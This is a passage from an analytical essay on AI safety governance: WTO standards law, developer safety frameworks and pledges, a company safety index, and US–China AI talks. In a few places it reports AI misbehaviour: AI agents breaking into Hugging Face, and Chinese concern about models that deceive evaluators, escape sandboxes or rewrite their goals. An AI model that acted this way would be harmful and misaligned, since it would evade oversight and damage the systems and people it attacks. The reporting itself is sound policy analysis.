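- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real needs without distorting markets or preferring one country's requirements where other countries' needs differ. Where possible, they specify performance instead of design.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
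- Development dimension: standards bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries participate, and do not exclude them in practice.

Most of this concerns procedure. Only the principle on effectiveness and relevance has much to do with what a standard contains.

### Two disputes over fish

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru challenged a European regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru wanted to sell another species, *Sardinops sagax*, under a name such as "Peruvian sardines". A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, permitted such names. The European side replied that a standard counts only if it was adopted by consensus.

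In 2002, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a standard need not be adopted by consensus to count as an international standard under the WTO agreement. ISO and IEC include consensus in their definition of a standard, but the WTO agreement leaves it out, and a note extends the agreement to documents "not based on consensus". The judges concluded that the negotiators had left it out on purpose. The ruling applies only to the WTO agreement, so a standards body may still require consensus for its own decisions. No one had shown that Codex lacked consensus in this case.

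Trade law can require a country to use a standard it voted against. A standard's international status is therefore weak evidence that every country endorses its content.

The 2012 decision in *US–Tuna II* depended on who could join a regional agreement, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). Mexico challenged the American rules for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" and argued that the United States should have used the AIDCP's definition. States whose vessels fished for tuna in the area could join while the agreement was open for signature. Any other state needed an invitation, which the existing parties had to approve by consensus. Mexico called this requirement a formality.

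The WTO Appellate Body held that an invitation is a formality only if a country receives it automatically after expressing interest. Mexico had not shown that invitations to join the AIDCP worked this way, so the AIDCP was not an international body and its definition was not an international standard. The judges relied on the six principles, which they treated as an agreement among WTO members about how to interpret the treaty. A body has to be open at every stage of a standard's development, and accession rules that disadvantage some countries in practice count against it.

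The United States had also complained that countries with an interest in consumers or conservation but no fishing fleet in the area could not join. The judges agreed that a standards body must not privilege particular interests. This resembles the argument from omission, since the countries with fishing fleets had decided what counted as safe for dolphins. AI safety rules would have the same weakness if only countries with frontier developers wrote them.

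The judges were more lenient on other points. A body may qualify after writing a single standard, even one that few countries use. However, it must have "recognized" activities in standardisation, and recognition by the countries that wrote the standard is not necessarily enough, because the resulting duties apply to every WTO member. According to a commentary, the ruling, *Tuna* (2012), brings closer scrutiny of the quality of international standards. The judges left open whether an international standard must also rest on consensus, so *EC–Sardines* may not have settled that question.

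The procedural test is better at showing who had a chance to object to a rule than whether the rule is good, so the ruling left open whether the dolphin-safe definition was good. Everyone can have reason to accept a rule even if a closed group wrote it, and opening the group to all countries doesn't prevent it from adopting a rule that suits whichever countries sent the most experts.

### The test applied to AI standards bodies

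Of the bodies that write AI standards, SC 42, with its broad membership, comes closest to meeting the WTO's six principles. ISO/IEC (2019) issued a guide for national bodies that supports these principles. About half of the roughly 250 people at an SC 42 plenary attend online, which spares poorer delegations the cost of travel. SC 42 is weakest on the development principle, since developing countries have many of the seats but few of the leading posts.

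Whether a network of AI safety institutes is open in the legal sense would depend on its admission rules. If existing members decide whom to invite, it has the same defect as the AIDCP. Chatham House urged the institutes' network to grow and to draw on more diverse views, but growth by selective invitation would not make it open. Admitting everyone after the founders had agreed on their safety thresholds would not be enough either. Fort's idea of submitting a smaller group's standards to SC 42 would help, because every member could then comment and vote on them, although the smaller group would still have chosen which risks to start with.

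A company consortium that admits only AI developers has a more basic problem, because the WTO's definition requires membership to be open to relevant bodies from all WTO members, and most countries have no frontier developer to send. Wide use of the consortium's guidance might help show that governments recognise its work, but it would not make the membership open.

A national committee by definition has no seats for other countries, so trade law does not require their governments to use its standards. Siemens may help draft a Chinese standard, but that does not give Germany a seat on the Chinese committee. Other governments may still find good reasons to copy a national committee's standards. Canada, for example, borrowed language from the EU's Digital Services Act for its proposed approach to AI, according to Chatham House, although it had no vote on that law.

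## Whether wide adoption by developers shows agreement

Developers in several countries now test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety frameworks and let outsiders examine a model before release. A company can adopt such norms without endorsing them, for example because it wants to sell in a market whose government insists on them. Wide adoption therefore doesn't by itself show agreement, though people who regard the norms as universal often cite it as evidence.

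### Six routes to the same practice

Companies come to follow a safety norm by at least six routes, and each tends to leave different traces in the public record.

| Route | Traces to look for |
|---|---|
| Conviction | The company starts before any rule exists, accepts a cost and continues when rivals stop |
| Access to a large market | Changes follow that market's legal deadlines, and the company's wording follows its law |
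| Imitation | The company's text resembles a document that a rival published earlier |
| Liability | Changes follow lawsuits or court rulings |
| Customers' demands | The company obtains certificates and uses them in its sales material |
| State order | Many companies act together at a state body's request and report to that body |

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules through markets the Brussels effect. The EU has strict rules, the capacity to enforce them and a market that few companies want to leave. If making a separate version for Europe would cost more than following the European rule everywhere, companies follow the rule everywhere, without any other government having to agree to it. Safety testing fits this pattern well, because one test before release covers every market where the company sells the model.

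METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for developers called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It marked which passages come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which from California's Senate Bill 53 and which from neither. METR says the template does not represent what it would recommend without regulatory requirements. Two companies that copy the template will therefore have similar frameworks partly because they face the same laws.

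But European law cannot explain how the frameworks began. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company policy followed that September, almost two years before the EU finished its code. Conviction and imitation better explain the early frameworks, although the law may now give companies a reason to keep them.

Liability may explain one change at OpenAI. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that in December OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the document that sets out how its models should behave. The timing fits a response to the lawsuit, but the case may also have persuaded people at the company that the old rules were inadequate.

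### Applying the pressure test

The pressure test can distinguish developers who adopted a standard out of conviction from those who did so for other reasons, but only when or where the pressure to adopt it is gone.

A company may keep a practice it doesn't endorse after the original pressure to follow it ends, because another pressure has replaced it or because the practice takes so little effort that nobody bothers to stop. A company that sincerely believes in a norm may also abandon it when its rivals do, since following it alone could lose customers without making anyone much safer. The best evidence of endorsement is a company that continues a burdensome practice when it could stop without penalty.

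Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to find evidence that developers act from conviction. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about cybersecurity incidents involving their AI agents, although no comprehensive federal rule required them to. The disclosures look like conviction, but OpenAI could hardly have relied on keeping its incident secret. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Hugging Face analysed the intrusion itself, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

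In the second case, the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found. The company said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville sees this as a sign that Chinese companies can disclose only what the government allows. If so, pressure can also suppress a practice, and a company's silence does not prove that it rejects the norm of disclosure.

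### Who kept the Seoul commitments

No law required companies to keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so compliance with them is close to a test of whether developers will follow safety standards without legal pressure. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the first sixteen signatories and gives a summit in France in early 2025 as the deadline for publishing a framework. By December 2025, twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had published one, some of them after the deadline.

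| Country | Signatories | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Z.ai and two others |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |

The companies that broke the promise came from five countries, not just China. But nine of the eleven American companies kept it, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Signing in Seoul was easy, and the promise seems to have meant little to the eight companies that broke it.

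A company that does not build frontier models has less to put in a framework, which may excuse some of the eight but does not excuse Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) when it was released. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

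AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes a detailed safety framework published by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese laboratory, which wrote it with the research group Concordia AI. The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework, using evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This shows that Chinese researchers consider the practice worth copying. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, which would bear the cost of delaying a product that failed the tests.

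### What 17 Chinese companies pledged

Most Chinese developers never signed the Seoul commitments, but many signed a similar document at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Z.ai, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they promised to:

- fund dedicated safety teams
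- test their models rigorously, including by red teaming
- strengthen the security of their data
- protect their software and hardware infrastructure
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight
- support research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots.

Imitation explains much of the text. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese and Western companies' commitments and finds similar promises and sometimes identical language. Singer argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international project before joining the original, because a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots.

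The state was also involved in the pledge. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry and closely with CAICT, a ministry think tank. CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they used for testing. Its request cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, so a state body was encouraging Chinese companies to learn from American ones. Earlier work by the alliance led to regulation, and companies may have signed because they expected this pledge to do the same.

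But the signatories do not seem to have been under strict orders. When the commitments were reissued in slightly expanded form in July 2025, DeepSeek was not among the signatories, and a company that prominent probably could not have ignored a direct instruction. Its absence also makes it harder to read its earlier signature as a firm commitment.

The two groups agreed on testing and transparency, but the Chinese document sets no red lines, which are thresholds the Seoul signatories promised not to cross. This is the most important difference between the two documents. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found such limits too restrictive because it wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese document is also more thorough on data security and has a provision on open-source models.

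### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act until the European standards are ready. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Future of Life Institute records the positions of nine leading companies:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
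| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach.

A signature is weak evidence of endorsement, because the Act applies to these companies anyway and signing makes it easier for them to show compliance. Mistral signed both this code and the Seoul commitments, but it has not published a framework and came last in the institute's index. xAI accepted the safety chapter, but the index's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

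Meta's rejection of the code is more informative. Meta also published a safety framework and later expanded it, which suggests that it objected to the code's terms more than to having such a framework. But it still has to comply with the AI Act, so its framework is not free of European pressure.

The Brussels effect should also reach Chinese developers if they value European customers enough. Their silence suggests it has not yet, although they may intend to comply without signing.

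### What METR found in twelve frameworks

METR read the twelve published frameworks and recorded which of nine elements each one contains.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
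| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The agreement is broad, but it is weaker on some of the elements that could burden a company most. All twelve companies promise some kind of accountability, but a third set no conditions for halting development. The sample is also biased towards agreement because it excludes companies that have not published a framework.

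METR counted written commitments, which companies can revise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the eight with conditions for halting development. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now consider whether competitors have similar safeguards. The earlier, unconditional promises did not hold under competitive pressure, but this is not necessarily a rejection of the norm, because a company may be willing to pause only if its rivals do too.

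### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, tries to measure companies' conduct as well as their promises. Its summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

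| Company | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | France | 0.33 |

The companies with failing grades include one each from the United States, China and Europe, and no company scored above a C+. If all nine endorse the same safety norms, most do not follow them very well.

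A count of Chinese model releases gives a similar impression. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The firm counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested it.

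The 3.6 per cent figure is easy to misread. As Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that releases many variants looks worse. The count includes 116 research models and starts two years before the first company framework. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages and gave no comparable figure for American developers. The figure also reflects only published tests, and companies may have run others.

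### Whether the index favours regulation through companies

American developers have mostly regulated themselves through published policies, while Chinese developers answer to regulators. An index that gives credit for published policies could therefore favour the American system, and several indicators in the AI Safety Index depend on such policies. One indicator gives credit for reporting to the G7 on safety practices, and the index notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country.

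The domain grades can help check for this bias. The table below shows their averages by country on the index's numerical scale, counting Google DeepMind as American. The averages are approximate because the published letter grades are rounded.

| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
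| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, where grades rely most on safety test results and documented incidents, but it is large where grades depend on what a company has published. This is what one would expect if the index favoured regulation through companies. But journalists and courts may also bring fewer Chinese incidents to light, which would raise the Chinese companies' grades on current harms.

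The institute knows about the problem. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and acknowledges that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments because their regulators expect other things of them. Even China's "recommended" standards have force, since regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised Chinese companies for labelling AI content and reporting incidents, both of which domestic law requires.

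In 2026 the reviewers gave the Chinese companies less credit, writing that their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". Giving less credit for legally required measures makes sense when judging what companies believe, but not when measuring safety, because a legal duty can protect people as well as a voluntary promise does. The same standard should also apply to American companies, which expanded their frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached, so their grades increasingly reflect a regulatory environment too.

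Bias probably does not explain the whole gap. The Future of Life Institute reports that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so state rules had not taken the place of the company frameworks used elsewhere. The index does not capture some relevant testing, though. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT has found serious safety problems in Chinese models but has published most of its results without naming the models. Regulators may learn something from such tests, but customers and foreign governments cannot tell which models failed.

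China may soon rely even more on the state, as it has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Once in force, the standard could make Chinese developers safer, but it could also make their compliance weaker evidence that they agree with it.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The American government's change of course in 2025 was something like a natural experiment, because it removed a pressure on developers and let researchers see what happened next. The new administration rewrote the government's guidance and declined to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain also declined, while China and more than 60 other signatories endorsed it. An American developer that had adopted safety practices only to please the government could then have dropped them.

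Several practices survived:

- **Safety frameworks.** All nine American companies that published one under the Seoul commitments still had it in December 2025, and the largest developers have since updated theirs.
- **Outside testing.** Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of an Anthropic model in 2025 for signs of misaligned behaviour, such as deception. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still had arrangements with outside testers.
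- **Shared guidance.** The Frontier Model Forum published four briefs between February and July 2025, on safety thresholds and biological risks. After a gap of six months it published six more by the end of July 2026, including one on testing models in several languages.

Developers weakened other practices besides the pledges to pause. Companies that had banned military uses of their models gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Fudan University reports that the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 as major developers revealed less about their training data and models.

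Companies mostly kept the practices that placed little burden on them and gave up some that limited their products or revealed their methods. Outside testing is a partial exception, since it takes time and can produce embarrassing results. But as federal pressure fell, legal pressure grew elsewhere. The EU completed its code in 2025, and California passed its disclosure law. The forum's guidance is less closely tied to any law, although an industry association may also publish guidance to try to avoid stricter rules.

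In June 2026 the federal government changed direction again. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. That month the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

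Most of the evidence on company practice predates these events. Afterwards, the Frontier Model Forum kept publishing, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' incidents, but neither practice was a response to the government's demand for early access. A developer that now shows the government a model before release may only want to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. The access companies gave testers before June 2026 is better evidence that they saw value in giving it.

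## When every country gains from a safety norm

Governments, like developers, often follow a norm because it serves them. Such a norm may still be universal, since any country has a reason to avoid a disaster. But a norm that benefits every country can benefit some much more than others, or the strongest countries alone may have chosen its terms.

A country has an interest in a norm if it would be better off with it. A value is a view about what is good or right, and people often act on their values even when doing so leaves them worse off. Two governments that disagree completely about free speech can both want their power stations to keep running. Agreeing about free speech doesn't guarantee shared interests either, since one ally may sell chips and the other buy them, and they can then want opposite rules on chip exports.

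A government's values still affect its interests. A government that wants to control political debate sees an uncensored chatbot as harmful, even if a more liberal government doesn't. Countries are most likely to share an interest in things that almost any government wants, such as avoiding an accidental war.

### Coordination and the dispute over terms

*Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), by the political scientist Arthur Stein, distinguishes two problems that lead states to make joint rules. In what Stein calls coordination, all the states want to avoid a particular outcome and can do so only by fitting their actions together. A coordination rule mostly enforces itself, because a state that breaks it alone hurts itself. In what he calls collaboration, such as arms control, every state would benefit from general restraint but each is tempted to cheat, so the rule needs monitoring.

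Choosing which side of the road to drive on is almost purely a coordination problem, because drivers want everyone to use the same side and have little reason to care which. With most international standards, countries have more reason to care which one is chosen. Suppose two countries need a common format for warning each other about AI accidents. Country 1 already uses format A, and Country 2 uses format B. In each cell of the table below, Country 1's gain comes first.

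| | Country 2 adopts A | Country 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 adopts A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Country 1 adopts B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both countries prefer either shared format to a mismatch. If Country 1 adopts A, Country 2 gets 3 by also adopting A and only 1 by keeping B, so it should switch. If Country 2 has already settled on B, Country 1 should switch to B for the same reason. The two payoffs add up to 7 under either shared format, so neither format is better for the world as a whole. But Country 1 prefers A and Country 2 prefers B, because each gets one more point that way.

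Country 2 preferred format B but accepted A, perhaps only because Country 1 moved first. An observer who later finds both countries using A might wrongly conclude that both think it is the better format.

A country can lose more by holding out than by giving in. If neither country can commit first, the game has another equilibrium, in which each insists on its own format 60 per cent of the time. Their choices then clash 52 per cent of the time, and each country gets 2.2 on average, less than the 3 it would have had by giving in. Tossing a coin to choose the format would give each country 3.5 on average, as would adopting A and having Country 1 transfer half a point to Country 2.

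Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that scholars of cooperation had paid too little attention to who gets their way. For example, all countries wanted rules on radio frequencies to prevent interference, but a rule of first come, first served suited the rich countries that already had transmitters. According to Krasner, a strong state can use its power in such a game to decide who plays, to move first or to change the other side's payoffs. Country 1 could change the payoffs by threatening to close its market to anyone who used format B.

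If the countries swapped places, Country 1 would argue for B instead of A, but it would still prefer A to a mismatch, because 3 is more than 1. The norm "use one format" therefore passes the reversal test, but the claim that the format has to be A does not.

### A norm that costs the follower more

A country usually gives something up by following a safety norm, even when everyone complies. Suppose a norm lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and each side would lose 100 in that disaster. The leader, the country with the most advanced AI, loses only 1 by complying, perhaps because its companies already do most of the required testing. The follower loses 6, because the norm also slows its attempt to catch up. The leader's net gain is 100*d* − 1, and the follower's is 100*d* − 6.

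| Probability removed (*d*) | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3% | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 4% | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 6% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 13 |

At 4 per cent, the leader gains 3 and the follower loses 2. The follower may take the danger as seriously as the leader does, but it refuses because it would give up 6 for protection worth 4.

The leader would also refuse the norm if it were in the follower's place, so the norm fails the reversal test. The leader can fix this by compensating the follower. Compensation worth 2.5 would leave each side 0.5 better off, and each would accept the deal from either position. Any amount between 2 and 3 leaves both better off. The compensation could be money, chips or free use of the leader's testing tools.

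No payment can make both sides gain from a norm unless their combined gain is positive. The combined gain here is 200*d* − 7, which is positive only when *d* is above 3.5 per cent. Above 6 per cent, both sides gain without any payment. At 10 per cent, the leader gains more than twice as much as the follower, but unequal gains alone do not make a norm fail the reversal test. This norm passes because the leader would accept a gain of 4 if it were the follower.

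Real governments do not know *d*, and they may estimate it differently. If the leader estimates 10 per cent and the follower 4 per cent, the leader can honestly say that it would accept the norm in the follower's place, but the follower will still refuse. They disagree about the evidence more than about fairness, so a joint study of the risk might do more good than a payment.

Rivals may also resent each other's gains. Suppose each side counts half of the other's gain as a loss. At 10 per cent, the follower gains 4 but subtracts 4.5, half of the leader's gain of 9, so it turns down a norm that would have protected it. Both sides would still accept the deal with the payment of 2.5, since each gains 0.5 and subtracts only 0.25. Between rivals, fair terms may therefore matter more than the size of the benefit.

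### Loss of control as a shared danger

The disaster in the example could be operators losing control of an AI system. People harmed by the system would have little reason to care which country built it.

The Chinese and US governments have both named this danger. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document, lists models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao, who spoke to The Indian Express. On 1 September 2026, China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, has said the two countries need to discuss uncontrollable AI agents.

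According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI. People who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed the worry as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

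Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could break into government, bank and hospital systems. The model alarmed officials in both governments, and the two sides discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before the presidents met in Beijing in May.

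Neither country changed its political system between 2024 and 2026, so a change of values probably doesn't explain the new interest. A higher estimate of the danger explains it better. In the worked example, raising *d* from 4 to 10 per cent turns the follower's refusal into acceptance. However, Mythos was frightening partly because of what people could do with it. A government that fears a rival's hackers has a reason to talk, but it may still think runaway AI is very unlikely.

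Leaders also use similar language about controlling AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that the development of AI should always be "under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that speakers at the UN Security Council, including Pakistan's foreign minister and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had said almost the same thing a day earlier. The phrase is easy to accept because every government can imagine itself in control. Governments share an interest in preventing AI that nobody controls, since none of them would gain from it. That shared interest doesn't extend to who should control a powerful system, because many governments would gain from being the only one to control it.

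### Proposals to slow frontier development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that developers may have to pace frontier AI if models become too capable for their safeguards. As Zhao describes the proposal, an independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory with continuing access to new models' training. Checkpoints would apply once a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Amodei combines this with efforts to preserve the American lead by blocking chip sales to China, preventing the theft of model weights and restricting unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

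There is a good argument for combining a slowdown with chip controls. Slowing down is what Stein would call a collaboration problem, since each developer can profit by continuing while the others wait. If chip controls hold the follower back, the leader can spend time on safety without first negotiating a treaty or monitoring Chinese data centres. Amodei has also claimed that a Chinese lead would threaten American security.

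On 14 September Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and about this claim. A spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reported the reply as a refusal to slow down. Zhao reads it as an objection to how Amodei framed the issue that takes no position on any particular way of pacing. Zhao's reading fits the words better, since the spokesman did not discuss evaluators or checkpoints.

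Zhao thinks Beijing is likely to weigh a safety proposal's competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits if the proposal also aims to keep the United States ahead. Two governments can then recognise the same risk and still reach opposite conclusions, as in the worked example, where they agree on *d* but face different costs. The usual remedy would be for the leader to compensate the follower, most obviously with access to chips, since Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. Amodei's package does the reverse and adds to the follower's cost.

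The package fails the reversal test. If Chinese laboratories led the field and Beijing proposed that everyone slow down while it cut off America's supply of chips, Washington would surely refuse. Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead suggests that he would object too.

A defender could answer that the positions are not interchangeable, because the world would be safer with a democracy in the lead. That may be true, but the argument then depends on a view about how to organize society, and governments that reject that view have no reason to accept the conclusion. Pacing combined with chip controls is therefore at best a norm among like-minded countries. Pacing alone has a better claim to universality, though the follower would still want to know whether a pause would freeze the existing order.

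Other countries share this suspicion. Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, raised a related problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A norm that favoured closed models might therefore deprive some of those it is meant to benefit of their defences.

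Regulation also accounts for part of the difference. Chinese rules mostly apply when a company offers a service to the public, although regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind it. The rules do not give independent evaluators ongoing access to laboratories. Zhao declined to say how much of the disagreement comes from regulation and how much from China's position in the race, because the two affect each other.

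By December the gap looked narrower in some places. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the American executives' calls to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei's checkpoints might well catch some of the same systems. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of powerful people with vested interests, and called for compulsory incident reporting. Xue Lan, the moderator, doubted that companies would know in advance when a model was about to cross a limit, which is a problem for Gao's restrictions as much as for Amodei's.

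Neither Amodei nor any of these people speaks for a government. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote before the summit with Xi, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. In November, he said that both leaders wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is therefore unclear whether the leading country's government would accept pacing, with or without chip controls.

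### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The two governments have found it easier to agree to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the teams. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, where they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for communication about AI incidents.

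China and the United States gave their dialogue different names. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese statement did not use it.

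The difference is harmless if officials on both sides know they are discussing the same technology, but it could matter for a channel for "SI incidents." Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an ordinary AI agent that hacked a hospital would not count. Neither government seems to use the term that narrowly, but the agreement also left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

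Progress afterwards was uneven. Bessent, He and the US trade representative spoke by video on 6 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported China's serious concern about recent American trade restrictions but did not mention AI. A few days later Bessent said the two countries were setting up the incident channel. They also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

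Trump and Xi met again three days later at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua quoted a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. So far, the evidence for a specific military agreement is Bessent's account of the talks.

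The promised second dialogue is less well documented. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. In December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of using its new chip and remote-computing rules to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

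### Why incidents are easier to agree on

An incident channel comes close to Stein's idea of coordination because neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. It is unclear how either government would then convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. A warning system helps both the country that has the accident and the country that suffers from it, and neither government knows in advance which it will be, so the norm of warning each other probably passes the reversal test.

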